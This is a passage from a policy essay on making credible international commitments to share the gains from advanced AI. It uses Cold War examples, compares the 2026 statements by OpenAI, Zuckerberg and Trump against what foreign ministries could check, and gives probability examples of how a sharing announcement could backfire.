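If an AI project promised South Africa 0.07 percent of its profits, payable every March once those profits passed $1 trillion a year, the country's finance minister would know when payments were due and that the first would be at least $700 million. If the money didn't arrive, everyone would know who had broken the promise. A promise that South Africa "will benefit from AI" gives the minister nothing to plan with.

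The plan need not settle in advance whether South Africa takes its share as cash, medicines or computing power, since its needs may change.

Vague assurances can cause disputes that last for decades. In February 1990, during talks on German reunification, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move an inch to the east. This assurance was never written into a treaty, and Russian and Western officials still disagree about what it covered.

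Private talks let governments explore terms without losing face. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States removed them the following year, but because that promise was secret, many people thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had simply given in. A Chinese leader who accepted a secret share of American AI profits could also appear to have simply given in.

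Secret terms also can't become common knowledge, and a leader who breaks them is less likely to face political consequences at home. It would therefore make sense to negotiate in private and then publish the terms, leaving out at most a few technical details. If the private talks failed, neither government would have to explain a public rejection.

Moorhouse's argument for early deals favours announcing a plan before any state has a clear lead, when each side might still need the protection. But a state gives up little by promising that early, for the same reason that a firm gives up little by signing the Windfall Clause, so the promise is weak evidence that the state will share. Inspections, or another signal that would hurt a state planning to cheat, could make the promise more credible. A state that waited until its lead was obvious would be promising to give up more, but its rivals might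 take the offer as terms of surrender.

### Presenting AI as a shared problem

Cotton-Barratt recommends good research on how AI could lead to war, and wants it to reach decision-makers so that the basic strategic situation becomes common knowledge. There should always be "clear and salient" options that every nuclear power prefers to war. Cotton-Barratt considers keeping leaders ignorant to avoid frightening them too unreliable to be a strategy, but accepts that it could occasionally lead to a better outcome.

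Cotton-Barratt also advises presenting AI as a problem that humanity faces together. The more people see it as a contest between nations, the more likely leaders are to act out of national pride and reject agreements that limit their sovereignty. As AI makes the world stranger, people will look for new ways to understand the world, so a good description might spread widely. A well-timed pause in AI development could give governments time to reach a common understanding, but a badly timed one could make the period after it more dangerous.

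Some leaders already talk this way. At a meeting with Trump in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked whether their countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). The phrase refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that in November Xi told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies, that they were like passengers in the same boat.

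Talking about a shared boat commits a country to little, however. At the same meeting, Xi announced $20 million for APEC cooperation and for institutions working on digital technology, clean energy and other subjects, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That is less than a cent for each of the region's roughly three billion people.

One side can also adopt the idea of a shared problem as its slogan. Reuters' *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025) reported that Xi promoted a global AI body at that year's APEC meeting, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. American officials may now hear an appeal to common interests as support for a Chinese proposal. The appeal might be more persuasive coming from a country such as Japan or Singapore, or from American and Chinese scientists speaking together.

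### Three statements from 2026

OpenAI's plan of 8 June 2026, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appears as *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) and, in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*, as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". Altman and Pachocki set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while working to share the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

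They mention no sums of money or terms on which other countries would receive anything. The only date they give is March 2028, by which they think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. A foreign ministry would therefore learn when to expect the rapid progress it might fear, but not when to expect a share of the gains. OpenAI's policy agenda (2026), published five days earlier, named "universal prosperity" as one of the company's principles and described a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. That description is also impossible to check.

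The most useful passage in the plan for other governments is about an international organisation to coordinate leading AI projects. Altman and Pachocki want it to enable coordinated action, including slowing the most advanced development when necessary. A ministry could ask OpenAI to support a specific treaty that would give such a body this power.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already have power over OpenAI. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's account of its change of corporate structure, describes nearly a year of talks with them, after which the company made several changes. A foreign ministry has no comparable way to make OpenAI keep its promises.

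Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more concrete offer on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*. He promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. He argues that this will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to its most valuable uses. But an auction measures value by what people can pay. If a firm in Seattle would pay $10 for an hour of computing and a clinic in Lilongwe could pay 50 cents, the clinic would get only what was left over.

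The essay is also about American power. Zuckerberg wants to keep export controls on chips, speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". He proposes giving the US government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets them. To his credit, he opposes restrictions on foreign open models, but a Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that "everyone" did not include the Chinese state.

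Readers in Southeast Asia noticed this tension. In Thailand, Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) observed that the essay was "explicitly about national power" despite its language about individuals. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, recall that Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access for developing countries in 2015. They think Facebook benefited most, by gaining new markets. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt ask who would control the distribution of superintelligence, since Meta could become more powerful by giving people powerful tools.

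Trump mostly spoke against AI regulation in his remarks to the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Reports differ on the kind of regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) also has "globalist", and reports that he was proud of America's position as world leader in AI. But IANS, citing White House pool reports, has "robust regulation", as does Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

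The difference matters to a foreign ministry because opposition to "globalist" regulation might leave room for strict American rules or a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing, while opposition to "robust" regulation would seem to exclude both. An official would need to confirm the president's position before citing it to him. None of these reports mentions an American offer to share anything, and Castillo and Kurtenbach note that Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips earlier that week.

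| Statement | What a foreign ministry could check | What it could hold the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | Which OpenAI models its citizens can use, and at what price; whether OpenAI supports a specific international body | The call for a body that can slow AI development, but only by public criticism |
| Zuckerberg, 10 August | Whether the free version is available and as capable as the paid one; whether Meta releases open models, which he promises "soon"; whether its board approves the safety criteria for new models | Free access and open models, but without a deadline or a minimum quality |
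| Trump, 19 November | The text of the chip rule and how officials apply it | Careful management of AI's "bad elements", with no stated measures |

Under the five-question test, none of the three statements fixes an amount or prevents the speaker from cancelling. Zuckerberg's offer is the easiest to verify, because a ministry would need only a phone and an internet connection to check whether the free version worked.

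### How an announcement could backfire

By announcing a plan to share the gains from AI, a country may reveal that it expects to win them. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that an American breakthrough is near. They also think there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would announce a plan this year if a breakthrough were near, and a 30 percent chance if one were not. If the United States then announces a plan, they should raise their estimate of a breakthrough to 46 percent, which might frighten them more than the offer reassures them. If both governments had agreed to publish plans on the same date regardless of their progress, the announcement would give Chinese leaders no reason to change their 30 percent estimate.

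Vague promises can also make people cynical, as they did in climate finance. Small promises that others can check might restore some trust. Suppose a ministry thinks a speaker is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and that an honest speaker keeps such a promise 90 percent of the time and a dishonest one 30 percent. If the speaker keeps it, the ministry's trust should rise from 50 to 75 percent, slightly more than B needed in the province example. If the speaker breaks it, trust should fall to about 13 percent. But a shrewd dishonest speaker would keep small promises to prepare for a large betrayal. If dishonest speakers kept them 80 percent of the time, a kept promise would raise trust only to 53 percent. Some early steps therefore have to be ones that a dishonest speaker would be very reluctant to take.

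An offer may encourage threats from countries that want more. Suppose A offers shares to ten countries and one of them threatens sabotage unless it gets an extra 5. Agreeing might hurt A less than the sabotage would, but if the other nine copied the threat, A would have to give up 50. A public formula for the shares would help A refuse, because everyone would see any exception. It would work best if countries lost their share for carrying out an attack and could regain it by stopping, so that they always had a reason to hold back.

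A formula won't stop a country that really could get more by fighting. If A offers B less than 40, B is in that position, and A would have to improve the offer for every country like B or accept the risk of an attack.

The last danger is that a plan could serve as an excuse to race. A company or government could argue that it has to win because it will share and its rivals won't, which is close to what Tan calls the saviour's trap. Zuckerberg claims that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to keep powerful models for themselves. If readers accept both claims, they have a reason to build and release AI faster. Altman and Pachocki at least also call for a body that could slow everyone down, including OpenAI.

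Asking whether the speaker would accept the same terms from a rival can expose such an excuse. MacAskill's formula would give China 0.89 percent of an American-led project, not counting any shares it bought. If China led the project instead and the United States received only the share for countries in good standing, it would get about 0.23 percent, because it has fewer people. On profits of $5 trillion a year, that would be about $12 billion, or $34 for each American. Congress would hardly see that as a good reason to stop competing, so Washington should not expect a similar offer to satisfy Beijing.
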